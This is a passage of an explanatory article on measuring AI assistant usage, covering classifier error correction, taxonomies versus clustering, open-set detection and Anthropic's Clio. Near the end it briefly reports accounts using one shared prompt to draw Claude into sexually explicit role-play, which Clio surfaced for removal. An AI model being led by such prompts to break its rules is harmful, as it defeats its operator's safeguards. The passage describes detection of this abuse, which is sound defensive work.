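Most of the false positives came from conversations that mixed a personal disclosure with a request. The 9% figure is closer to the truth if these mixed conversations became more common, because false positives would have risen with them, while 18% is closer if the growth was in purely expressive conversations. One of the two researchers read 100 "Expressing" conversations from each country and found that nearly all contained a request, which favours the lower figure. A new hand-labelled sample from the final months would be much better evidence.

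The pooled error rates may not fit each country either. The hand-labelled sample had about 50 conversations per country, even though India supplied 44% of all conversations. Agreement on intent also varied, from a κ of 0.44 in Nigeria to 0.72 in Brazil. These error rates cannot correct OpenAI's figure of 11% for "expressing", because OpenAI defined the category differently and labelled single messages.

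### Prediction-powered inference

A provider can also correct a labelled share without estimating sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference, people label a small random sample of the traffic, and the classifier labels both that sample and a much larger one. With each label counted as 1 or 0, the estimate is:

prevalence = average machine label in the large sample + average of (human label − machine label) in the small sample

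In the health example, the average difference over the 1,000 conversations is 10 − 13.5, or −3.5 percentage points. If the classifier labels 14.2% of a million conversations, the estimate is 14.2 − 3.5, or 10.7%. The classifier over-labels both sets of conversations by the same amount on average, so adding the negative difference removes that error.

This works only if both samples come from the same traffic and the classifier was trained on neither, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) explains. A provider that adjusted its prompt until the classifier did well on the 1,000 conversations would need a new sample to correct its rates.

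The benefit over human labels alone is a narrower interval, but only if the classifier is good enough. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with inaccurate predictions, the original method can give wider intervals than the human labels would by themselves. It adds a number, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the classifier:

prevalence = human share in the small sample + λ × (machine share in the large sample − machine share in the small sample)

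Setting λ = 0 ignores the classifier, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the classifier is biased, and that a suitable λ ensures the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

The table below applies these methods to the two invented classifiers. It shows approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points, assuming people label a random sample and the classifier labels a million conversations.

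| Method | Health (prevalence 10%; 1,000 human labels) | Threats (prevalence 0.2%; 10,000 human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 | ±0.09 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±1.7 | ±0.16 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±1.4 | ±0.14 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±1.2 | ±0.08 |

For health, using the classifier with the best λ, about 0.65, makes an estimate from 1,000 human labels as precise as one from roughly 2,250 labels without it. For threats, both the Rogan-Gladen correction and the original prediction-powered method do worse than ignoring the classifier and counting the threats people found. False positives outnumber real threats by more than two to one, so correcting for them adds more noise than the classifier removes. Even the best λ, about 0.26, narrows the interval only slightly.

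The advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that the human-labelled conversations don't have to be a random sample of all traffic. A provider can collect extra examples of a rare category to measure sensitivity, whereas finding 100 threats in a random sample would mean reading about 50,000 conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for dividing a fixed number of human labels between members and non-members of the category to get the shortest interval. For threats, more than 99% of the labels should go to non-members, because specificity is the main source of uncertainty.

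### When calibration expires

Error rates describe how a particular classifier performs on particular traffic, and both change. The Rogan-Gladen correction stays accurate after some of these changes. For example, if health conversations fell from 10% to 5% of traffic and nothing else changed, the classifier would label 9.25% of conversations as health, and the correction would give the right answer of 5%. Prediction-powered inference with the old human labels would give 5.75%, because its correction of −3.5 points was estimated when health conversations were twice as common. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs a new human-labelled sample for each period.

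The Rogan-Gladen correction fails when the mix of conversations outside the category changes. Suppose that questions about sick pets grow to 4% of traffic, replacing other conversations that are not about human health, and that the classifier labels half of them "health". The labelled share rises from 13.5% to 15.3%, and the corrected estimate rises from 10% to 12.1%. The provider would report that health use had grown by a fifth, with a credible-looking confidence interval, when it had not grown. Changes in the mix of conversations inside the category can cause similar errors by altering sensitivity.

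A validation sample drawn from a different source has this problem from the start. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* warns that if some kinds of content are harder to label than others, error rates from a convenient set of examples can make the correction wrong. OpenAI's test on WildChat conversations has this risk.

The provider also needs to measure error rates again whenever it changes the classifier model or rewords the prompt. If a model update lowered the threat classifier's specificity from 0.995 to 0.994 and the provider kept using the old figure, threats would seem to rise by more than half. Measuring the new rates takes fairly little work, because the provider can run the new classifier on conversations that people have already labelled. Those labels remain usable as long as the category's definition and the kind of traffic stay the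 same.

A change in the assistant itself is easier to overlook. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* says that analysts can reuse Rogan-Gladen error rates across the models being judged only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. OpenAI's classifiers read ChatGPT's replies as part of their context, so if a new version of the assistant writes longer or warmer replies, the error rates may change even if the classifiers themselves stay the same.

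Calibration can also fail when the validation sample lacks a new use. The court papers from the earlier example make up 0.5% of traffic, so a random sample of 194 conversations has a 38% chance of including none. Even a larger sample will include none if the provider drew it before the use began. Some of these papers are restraining orders that quote threats. If the classifier wrongly labels one in five of the court-paper conversations as threats, the corrected rate of threats rises from 0.2% to 0.31%, the same increase that the unnoticed error in specificity caused.

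No correction can recover the prevalence of the court papers themselves. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model that checked conversations with transaction-handling agents flagged nothing in one batch, although the batch contained problems. The paper concludes that in such a case "no reweighting of that signal can recover the truth". A classifier without a label for court papers labels 0% of conversations as court papers, so its sensitivity for them is 0 and its specificity is 1. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives zero divided by zero.

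## What a fixed taxonomy does with a use it has no category for

A classifier has to label the court-papers conversations even though none of the provider's 24 categories mentions them. It may put them all into one broad category, such as general advice, put them into the residual category, or scatter them over several categories depending on how each user phrases the request. With a real use, all three would probably happen to some extent, but they affect the figures very differently.

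### Absorbed, set aside or scattered

Chatterji and colleagues found that general how-to advice made up 8.5% of ChatGPT messages. Suppose the provider has a category of that size and the classifier puts every court-papers conversation into it. The new conversations make up 0.5% of traffic, so the category's share rises to 0.995 × 8.5% + 0.5%, or about 9.0%.

With a million conversations before and a million after, the margin of error on the change is about 0.08 percentage points, so the provider can be confident that the category grew, but it can't tell why. More people may have asked how to fix their bicycles because it was spring, or a new classifier model may apply the definition more broadly. Changes of this size are also routine. "Seeking Information" grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in a year, or about half a point every 18 days. If questions about bicycles fell by half a point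 in the same month, the category's share wouldn't change.

A new use is easier to find if it ends up in the residual category. If that category normally holds 2% of traffic, the court papers raise it to about 2.5%, an increase of a quarter, compared with a twentieth for the advice category. A person who read 100 conversations from the residual category would find about 20 that involved court papers, compared with five or six in the advice category. They would also have less reason to read the advice category.

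This depends on the classifier using the residual category properly. OpenAI's instruction that "other" should be rare pushes new uses into the named categories. Some models instead overuse the residual category. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a test of how language models label Bengali social media posts, GPT and Grok far too often chose "Other" for posts that people had sorted into categories such as technology and education. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), which tested language models on requests to an IT help desk, the most common mistake in seven of eight set-ups was to label a ticket "Miscellaneous" when it belonged elsewhere. One set-up did this to 72 tickets about access, including "password hello please help passwords guest thank". If the provider's classifier made this mistake with 5% of ordinary conversations, the residual category would grow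 to more than 7% of traffic, and only about one in 15 of its conversations would concern court papers.

Scattering, where one use is split across several existing categories, is the hardest outcome to notice. OpenAI's taxonomy makes it likely because some of its categories are subjects and others are operations. If a tenant asks what her eviction summons means, her request counts as specific information. If she asks how to respond, it counts as how-to advice, and if she asks for a draft reply to the court, it counts as personal writing. A photograph of the summons could count as image analysis, and a summons in a language she can't read could count as translation. A father who describes his custody dispute at length may have his request classified as "relationships and personal reflection".

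If the court papers spread evenly over those six categories, each gains less than 0.1 points. For a category that starts at 8.5%, the net rise after dilution is about 0.04 points, which is half the margin of error even with a million conversations in each period. Adding categories would not necessarily help, because a list with ten kinds of writing and five kinds of translation would scatter the court papers further. A single category for legal matters would collect most of them.

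### The same conversations under both methods

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied both clustering and OpenAI's taxonomy to the same conversations, which allows a direct comparison. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a platform that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant exported their complete ChatGPT history, and a script on their own device removed names and contact details before the upload. The resulting dataset contains 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

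GPT-5-mini assigned each conversation one of OpenAI's 24 categories. Separately, the researchers used software to group each country's conversations by similarity, first into 500 small groups and then into 36 to 53 topics. One language model drafted names for the topics, a model from another company checked them, and the researchers reviewed the results.

OpenAI's categories did show some differences between countries. India led in programming, Nigeria in personal writing, Brazil in health and self-care, and Pakistan in translation. Clustering produced more specific topics, and the table lists some of the largest beside the OpenAI category that seems closest to each.

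| Topic found by clustering | Share of the country's conversations | Closest of OpenAI's 24 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | Brazil 9.2%, India 8.0% | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care |
| Urdu–English translation | Pakistan 7.2% | Translation |
| Current affairs | Nigeria 7.0% | Specific information |
| Online earning | Pakistan 5.9%, India 5.7% | None |
| Self-reflection and emotional conversations | Brazil 5.5% | Relationships and personal reflection |

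Religious questions also formed topics of their own in Nigeria and Pakistan, and OpenAI's list has no category for them either.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that several of these clusters "have no counterpart in the OpenAI taxonomy", naming translation, self-reflection, online earning and current affairs. This is wrong for translation and self-reflection, which each have a category. Their own classifier results had already put Pakistan first in translation. They are more accurate in their discussion, where they say that the label "Translation" does not show that people in Pakistan mostly want Urdu and English. The claim is true of online earning and religion. Current affairs has a partial counterpart in "specific information", which was meant to include current events along with nearly every other kind of fact. They also say that the taxonomy folds health into a generic category, which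 is true of OpenAI's seven groups but not of the 24 categories beneath them.

The study's figures describe its participants rather than the populations of their countries. Two-thirds of the participants were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. All of them did paid tasks online, and the researchers say that recruiting them this way plausibly inflated the number of ChatGPT conversations about earning money online. Heavy users also count for more. The Urdu–English topic contains about 2,100 conversations, and with only 206 participants in Pakistan, a few dozen people who translated often could have supplied most of them.

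The researchers did not measure how accurate the topic labels were. The hand labels for the 194 conversations covered only work and intent. The researchers checked the 24-category labels only by comparing the totals with OpenAI's published shares, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total. For the clusters, they relied on the checking model and their own review of the cluster names.

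In effect, clustering also has a residual category. Between 5% and 9% of each country's conversations ended up in no topic, typically because they were very short, off-topic, full of code, or in several languages. That is between 10,000 and 18,000 conversations, enough to contain many uses the size of the court papers, at 0.5%.

A topic's absence from one country's results is weak evidence that people there don't use AI for it. Religion appears as a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan, but one of the researchers read a sample of Brazilian conversations and found a user who had pasted in a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation. Emotional conversations were among the 15 largest topics only in Brazil, but India also had a topic called "emotional struggles, self-worth". The researchers clustered each country's conversations separately, so the software could draw topic boundaries differently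 for each country. Brazil had 36 topics and Pakistan had 53, so a small use was more likely to get its own topic in Pakistan.

### Missing categories and coarse ones

An analyst looking at the published shares won't see a use if its category is too coarse, meaning the definition clearly covers the use along with much else, or if a category is missing, meaning no definition covers the use. These two problems make the figures wrong in different ways.

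The category "translation" is too coarse to measure Urdu–English translation, but its share is still correct for translation as a whole and gives an upper limit. If 9% of conversations in Pakistan were translation, at most 9% could be Urdu–English translation, apart from classifier errors. The provider only has to divide the category to find the Urdu–English share. No category gives an upper limit for online earning, because those conversations may be classified as how-to advice, specific information, creative ideation or anything else. They also raise the shares of those categories, so a reader who takes "how-to advice" to mean help with household tasks will overestimate how common that help is.

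Counting how often each of the taxonomy's labels appears in a cluster can distinguish the two cases. If nine in ten conversations in the Urdu–English cluster have the label "translation", the category is too coarse. If the online-earning cluster is spread over five labels with no majority, a category is missing. Anyone can make this count, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data release lists both the OpenAI category and the cluster for every conversation.

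OpenAI's list covers health insurance poorly. The definition of its health category concerns the body and does not mention bills or insurers. But according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), OpenAI counted between 1.6 and 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance, including requests for help with claims and billing. At the mid-2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, that is about 0.01% of traffic. So a company can count even a tiny use, but only after somebody thinks to look for it.

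Whether the court papers have a category depends on the list. OpenAI's list has no category for law. Rutgers University's *A year of what people ask AI*, the summary page of its State of the Prompt project, has a subject for politics, government and law, which accounts for 7.8% of conversations. Of these, 53% concern the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% concern society at large. The court papers would fit under that subject, but an analyst who saw only a share labelled "politics" would probably assume the conversations were arguments about elections.

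### How the choice of categories decides the headline

The Rutgers project covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from 65,689 American adults, held between July 2025 and June 2026. A language model read the user's side of each conversation and chose its main subject from a list of 28. The project's headline finding was that health was the biggest subject, at 10.2%, ahead of work and making images. That finding could not have come from OpenAI's seven groups, which include health under practical guidance. If Rutgers had divided health into two equal subjects, each would have had 5.1%, and another subject would probably have come first.

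Even for health alone, the measured share of use depends on what the analyst counts. OpenAI told Axios that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide were about health care. Rutgers reports that 10.2% of conversations were mainly about health, but its figure rises to 22% when a classifier checks every conversation for health content and emotional support is included. OpenAI's figure may differ from Rutgers' partly because the users differ, and because OpenAI counted messages rather than conversations. Both Rutgers figures come from the same panel, so those differences can't explain the gap between them. Emotional support makes up a fifth of the larger figure, so leaving it out still gives nearly 18%. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from conversations where health was secondary, such as a request for a letter to an employer about sick leave.

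Clustering has the same problem. In Brazil, health makes up 9.2% of conversations if you count only the largest health cluster, and 17.3% if you count every cluster whose name matched the researchers' keywords for health and medicine. Someone still has to decide what counts as health, although with clustering they decide after seeing the conversations.

Rutgers also puts conversations with an unclear subject in the same category as those whose subject is not on the list. OpenAI labels the two separately, which is more useful for discovery because a group of court papers, for example, is easier to notice when it isn't mixed with messages that say only "ok" or "continue".

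### Getting a classifier to signal that something is new

A developer can also try to make the classifier flag conversations that don't fit the list, instead of waiting for somebody to read the residual category. Researchers call this open-set recognition. The system must decide whether a text belongs to a known category and, if so, which one. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, list three errors it can make. In a false acceptance, it gives a known label to something new, as when it puts the court papers in an existing category. In a false rejection, it flags something familiar as new. In a misidentification, it correctly treats a text as familiar but gives it the wrong known label.

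The simplest method uses the classifier's confidence. Many classifiers score each category and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If the highest probability is low, say below 50%, the system flags the conversation.

The trouble is that these probabilities only compare the listed categories with one another. Suppose a question about a bicycle scores 7 for how-to advice and 2 for each of the other 23 categories. The usual formula, called softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

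probability of how-to advice = e⁷ / (e⁷ + 23 × e²) ≈ 87%

A question about a summons might fit every category badly, scoring 2 for how-to advice and −3 for the rest. It fits how-to advice much less well than the bicycle question does, but its probability is again 87%, because the conversion uses only the differences between scores, and those are the same. A wrong label can therefore get the same probability as a right one, and no threshold on that probability can separate the two.

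A classifier can be confidently wrong even when the correct category is on its list. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on CLINC150, a public set of requests to a virtual assistant in 150 categories. Jev's top answer was right 92.6% of the time. The researchers also used its probabilities to build shortlists of possible categories, which could omit the true category at most 1% of the time. But on 1.8% of the examples used to calibrate the shortlists, Jev assigned the true category a probability that rounded to zero. Staying within the 1% limit therefore meant including categories with zero probability, so every shortlist contained all 150 and was useless. When a use has no category, the classifier can never assign the true answer any probability.

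Language models that report their own confidence have not solved this. In the help-desk study, the models' confidence scores distinguished poorly between right and wrong labels. A cautious policy avoided most errors, mainly by passing almost every ticket to a person.

A better method measures how far a conversation is from known examples. Erlygin and Zaytsev describe the standard version, which compares the text's embedding with a typical point for each category and rejects the text if even the closest is not similar enough. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, use two centre points per category, since people word the same request in different ways. Around each centre they draw a boundary:

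radius = average distance of the known examples + λ × standard deviation of those distances

The number λ controls how generous the boundary is. The system flags any text that falls outside every boundary.

Xu and colleagues hid half the categories in each of three public datasets and tested how well different methods recognised the hidden ones as new. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity. A score of 100 means perfect detection.

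| Method | Assistant requests | Programming questions | Banking questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 64 | 27 | 46 |
| A separate yes-or-no classifier for each category | 87 | 71 | 73 |
| Distance from known examples | 92 | 90 | 88 |

The middle row supports the explanation above. The probabilities from separate yes-or-no classifiers don't have to add up to 100%, so all of the classifiers can return "no", and detection improves greatly.

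These scores probably overstate how well the distance method would work for a provider, because the researchers used some examples of out-of-scope requests to choose λ, and a provider can't collect examples of a use it hasn't thought of. Xu and colleagues also point out that it is easy to put a new request in a known category that it resembles. For example, "What does this letter from the court mean?" is close to "What does this letter from my bank mean?", and an assistant that receives many questions about letters may well accept both.

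A larger problem is that new uses are rare in real traffic. In the test, half the categories were hidden, so roughly half the questions were new. An F1 of 90 could then mean that the method catches 90% of new questions and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. At the same rates, it would flag 4,500 court-papers conversations and 99,500 familiar ones in the provider's million conversations, so only about one flag in 23 would be right. Court papers would still be nearly nine times as common among the flagged conversations as in the traffic as a whole, which makes the flagged conversations a good place to search. But the number of flags would be little help in judging whether anything new has appeared.

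A classifier that works from a prompt can also have a "none of these" option. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the 150 assistant categories and let it label a request out of scope. They compared it with RoBERTa, a much smaller model they trained on labelled examples, some of them out of scope.

| | Claude Haiku | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests detected | 85.6% | 58.1% |
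| Ordinary requests given the right category | 89.2% | 96.0% |
| Ordinary requests wrongly flagged (implied by the published scores) | about 3.5% | about 0.2% |

Rodrigues and Vas recommend the language model where detecting out-of-scope requests matters for safety. That makes sense when missing one could cause harm, but the choice is less clear for discovering a rare use. If these rates carried over to the provider's traffic, Claude would flag about 4,300 court-papers conversations along with 35,000 false alarms, so about one flag in nine would be right. RoBERTa would find only 2,900, but more than half of its flags would be right. Someone reading 100 flagged conversations would see the pattern much sooner in those flagged by RoBERTa.

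The rates probably would not carry over to a broad taxonomy. The 150 categories in that test are narrow requests, such as asking for an account balance, and a summons plainly belongs to none of them. But almost any question could fit under "Specific information", so a careful model might follow its instructions and never choose "none of these".

Rodrigues and Vas also trained RoBERTa on 75 of the categories and tested it on the other 75. It scored 0%, because it could produce only the labels it had learned. Claude, given a list of the new categories in its prompt, scored 93.9% with no retraining. Providers that classify by prompt can therefore easily add a category for court papers once somebody knows it is needed.

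Open-set recognition can flag a use as new but doesn't distinguish one new use from another. *Attribute-Evidence Learning with Multimodal Prompt for Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) defines generalized category discovery as a task that does both. The system starts with a small set of labelled examples from known categories and a large unlabelled set that contains both known and unknown categories. It has to recognise the known categories and sort the rest into meaningful new groups. This closely matches the provider's situation. An older version of the task, novel category discovery, assumes that everything unlabelled is new, which is never true of an assistant's traffic.

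Results so far are modest, and many of them come from images. *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) tested several methods on deliberately degraded photographs of birds. With one widely used image model, the best method was right on only about 16% of photographs from new categories. Stronger image models helped most of the adapted methods recognise known species but not discover new ones. PACT, the method the paper proposes, improved accuracy by 29.9 percentage points for known species and 13.9 for new ones. *Learning Like Humans* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods often draw unreliable boundaries between similar categories. Questions about a summons, a parking fine and a letter from the tax office are also similar, and unlike bird species, they have no agreed classification against which to check the groups.

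## How clustering finds uses that are on no list

Anthropic's Clio starts with no list of categories, only a sample of conversations and a question to ask about each one. The technique was already in use before 2024, and Tamkin and colleagues cite several earlier systems that embedded, grouped and summarised ordinary text. But Clio applied it to a million conversations with a major assistant, and Anthropic published the prompts and most of the settings, so readers can follow a single conversation through the whole process.

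### From a quiz question to a cluster

The paper's worked examples come from WildChat because its text is public. In one, a user pasted a question asking which of several things "was NOT an issue that the Colonists had with England (1 Point)".

Clio first extracts a facet, which is one attribute of the conversation, such as its language or the task requested. Software can count some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, a small language model (originally Claude 3 Haiku) reads the conversation and answers a fixed question, in this case "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model has to answer in English, in at most two sentences, and without proper nouns. Here it wrote that the user wanted answers to multiple-choice questions about the colonies' relationship with England, which broke the rule against proper nouns.

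An embedding model then turns that summary into 768 numbers. Because Clio embeds the summary rather than the conversation, two conversations end up close together if their summaries are similar. This helps with uses spread over many languages, because a Spanish speaker's question about a summons and a Polish speaker's both become English sentences about a summons.

Next, an algorithm called k-means groups nearby summaries into clusters, and a stronger model (originally Claude 3.5 Sonnet) names each cluster. The model reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 of the closest summaries outside it, so that the name reflects what sets the cluster apart.

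A large run produces thousands of clusters, too many to browse, so Clio builds a hierarchy. It groups similar clusters into batches of about 40 and has Claude propose broader headings for each batch. Claude then removes duplicate headings, assigns every cluster to the heading that fits best, and renames the headings to match the clusters assigned to them. Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough to read.

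| Level | Where the quiz question ended up |
|---|---|
| Base cluster | Answering or writing multiple-choice questions about history and politics |
| Intermediate | Multiple-choice questions on any subject |
| Top | Help with academic work and teaching materials |

Finally, analysts explore the clusters on a map or in a tree. They can colour the map by size, growth or another facet, for example to see which clusters contain the most Spanish. Most staff see only names, descriptions and totals, but a few authorised people can open example conversations.

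Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, at 2024 prices and assuming an average of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per conversation. Of that, $45.00 was for writing the summaries, $3.75 for naming 1,000 clusters, and $0.06 for building the hierarchy. A person reading one conversation per minute would need about 200 working days to read 100,000 conversations.

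### How k-means forms the groups

The k in k-means is the number of clusters, which the analyst chooses in advance. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick k starting points as centres.
2. Assign every text to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the texts assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no text changes cluster.

Each round lowers the total squared distance between the texts and their centres, or leaves it unchanged.

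Suppose each embedding is a single number, the texts are at 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 20, and k is 2, with starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, the text at 1 forms the first cluster and the other six form the second, so the centres move to 1 and about 9.7. In the second round, the texts at 2 and 3 switch to the first cluster, and the centres move to 2 and 13.25. After that nothing changes, so the final clusters are {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12, 20}.

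The text at 20 is far from everything else, but k-means must assign every text to a cluster. With k set to 3, that text could have had its own cluster. The result also depends on the starting points, so analysts often run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the tightest clusters.

Tamkin and colleagues tried other methods and found that k-means worked surprisingly well, even though conversations form a continuum rather than separate clumps. Because of this continuum, many boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary. For example, there is no clear break between questions about a summons and questions about a landlord's warning letter, but k-means will draw a line somewhere between them.

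### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outside research groups. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the facet questions and received only the totals and cluster descriptions.

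According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Claude answers the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the tool clusters the open-ended answers and tallies the multiple-choice ones.

Anthropic (2026) reported in June that its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, had switched from seven-day samples to daily samples of conversations. Analysts can now follow a cluster of requests hour by hour. The company also added a classifier that sorts Claude's outputs into more than 30 categories.

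### What the settings can hide

The facet question determines which differences between conversations the clusters can reflect. If the provider in the court-papers example asks what task the user wants done, the answer for many of those conversations will be "explain a legal document", and they may end up in the same cluster as questions about leases and job contracts. Asking what event the user is dealing with would be more likely to group tenants facing eviction together, including those who didn't paste in a document.

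Anthropic found that a poorly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. Its staff revise their questions over weeks. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual.

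If a question requires an answer about every conversation, it can create a pattern that doesn't exist. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running and might conclude that somebody who wanted book recommendations dislikes it, because reading is stationary. A question about what went wrong in each conversation would produce clusters of problems even if nearly all the conversations were fine. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to filter the conversations with a classifier first. It withheld all the results from one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had made them misleading.

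The number of clusters determines how small a use can be and still get its own name. In the provider's sample of a million conversations, about 5,000 involve court papers. With 100 clusters, the average cluster holds 10,000 conversations, so the court papers would make up at most half of one, probably with a name like "explain official documents". With 1,000 clusters, they could fill about five. With 10,000 clusters, they could fill about 50, including one on eviction notices and another on custody at Christmas. An analyst might then not realise how large the use was overall. Anthropic keeps its own cluster counts secret because they would help people work out how much coordinated activity could escape notice.

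For privacy, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. If the minimum is 100 accounts, a use must make up at least 0.01% of a sample of a million conversations to appear, even if every conversation comes from a different account and they all land in one cluster. In a sample of 250,000, it must make up at least 0.04%. A larger k also makes clusters smaller on average. If the court papers were split into 50 clusters of about 100 conversations each, many of those clusters could fall below the minimum and be discarded.

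Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the pilot's clusters. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise this minimum number of users substantially. A larger sample could make up for the higher minimum, but it would cost more. Staff also redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, including descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards, so outsiders can't discover those methods from the released data.

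Summaries lose details before clustering begins. In the quiz example, "(1 Point)" suggests that the user was taking a graded test. The summary left that out, and the resulting cluster covers both answering quiz questions and writing them. If thousands of students were cheating on tests, the cluster's name would not show it. The ban on proper nouns also obscures uses that involve one company, product or public figure, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures may hide some important clusters of this kind.

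### Methods that leave outliers unassigned

Density-based clustering groups texts that are crowded together and leaves the rest unassigned, as "noise". The analyst typically sets the smallest group that counts as a cluster, and the algorithm determines the number of clusters. With the seven texts from the earlier example and a minimum size of three, it would find {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12} and leave out the text at 20.

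In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) tested BERTopic, a popular tool of this kind. It compresses each embedding, to five numbers in their set-up, then applies HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm. On 2,974 requests to a voice assistant, BERTopic found 67 clusters. People had sorted the same requests into 60 detailed intents and, separately, into 18 broad domains. The number of clusters is close to the number of intents but nearly four times the number of domains, and density alone can't show which level of detail an analyst wants. On 18,331 posts from 20 online discussion groups, BERTopic found 272 clusters.

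For discovery, the unassigned texts work much like a residual category. Somebody can read them or cluster them again, whereas k-means would have put them in clusters named after something else. But a real use can also end up as noise if people phrase it in very different ways. Requests about court papers are a likely example, since users may paste in a summons, photograph it or just describe their situation.

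Analysts can also lose this benefit by accident if they use BERTopic's option to move every outlier into a nearby cluster. Löwe and Silcock used it on the five datasets where every text had a human-assigned category. That makes sense when scoring against a complete set of labels, but a provider looking for new uses should leave the option off.

### When a cluster is something new

A cluster shows that a group of conversations resemble one another. It does not show that they are new.

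The provider can check whether the existing list covers a cluster by counting the taxonomy's labels inside it, as in the Urdu–English translation example. To find out whether the use has appeared before, the provider has to compare the cluster with earlier conversations.

A provider can look for new uses by keeping the cluster centres from an earlier run and measuring how far each new centre is from the nearest old one. A large distance suggests a topic that the earlier run lacked. But two runs on identical traffic also produce somewhat different centres. To learn how much difference is normal, the provider can split the older sample in half, cluster each half separately and measure the distance between matching centres. The facet question and the embedding model have to stay the same between runs, because changing either one shifts the positions of the summaries.

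Distance can miss a new use that resembles an old one, as court papers resemble leases. A better test is to assign older conversations to the new clusters. Suppose the court-papers cluster contains 5,000 of this month's million conversations. If 4,800 of a million conversations from a year ago also fall into it, people were already using the assistant this way and the provider has only now noticed. If only 200 do, the use has probably grown about 25-fold. Some of those 200 may be there only because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, even when none fits well, so someone should read a few dozen of them.

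A cluster's growth is easy to measure but often misleading. According to Anthropic, conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. An automatic alarm for fast-growing clusters would have gone off, although people file taxes every year. Shorter cycles can cause the same mistake. Personal conversations rise from around 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. A provider that compared a Tuesday with a Saturday would find dozens of apparently growing uses. Comparing the same days of the week, and the same weeks of the year where older data exists, removes most of these false signals.

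Chance produces false alarms too. If a provider tests 5,000 clusters for growth, and the test wrongly flags 1% of those that have not grown, the provider will get about 50 false alarms in each run.

So a person still has to read the flagged clusters. That person can recognise a tax deadline, a school holiday or a new product feature that changed what users could do, and can judge whether it matters that a use is new. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's clusters as leads that need further checking before anyone bases decisions on them.

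### Abuse that no single conversation reveals

In late September 2024, Clio produced a large cluster of conversations in which many different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, since any small business might want such keywords. But when a few authorised staff investigated the accounts, they found an automated network producing spam to manipulate search results and removed it.

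The evidence for this network was the repetition across accounts, so a classifier that judges conversations one at a time could not have found it, however accurate it was. Tamkin and colleagues say that simple text matching would also have missed several of the schemes because of the formats they used, but Clio grouped them because they had similar meanings.

Clio found two other schemes this way. In one, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic generally doesn't ban an account for one such violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In the other, a few high-traffic accounts were reselling access to Claude.

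The version of Clio that researchers use might have missed the resellers, since it discards clusters with too few accounts. For safety work, Anthropic runs a version without those minimums. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that this version's results can be linked back to individual accounts, so only a small number of staff may see them. Even this version finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it would not pick out one person planning serious harm.

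A cluster alone doesn't prove coordination, since thousands of unconnected people ask similar questions about tax in April. In all three cases, the decisive evidence came from investigating the accounts, and Anthropic said it did not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster.

### Having language models write the categories

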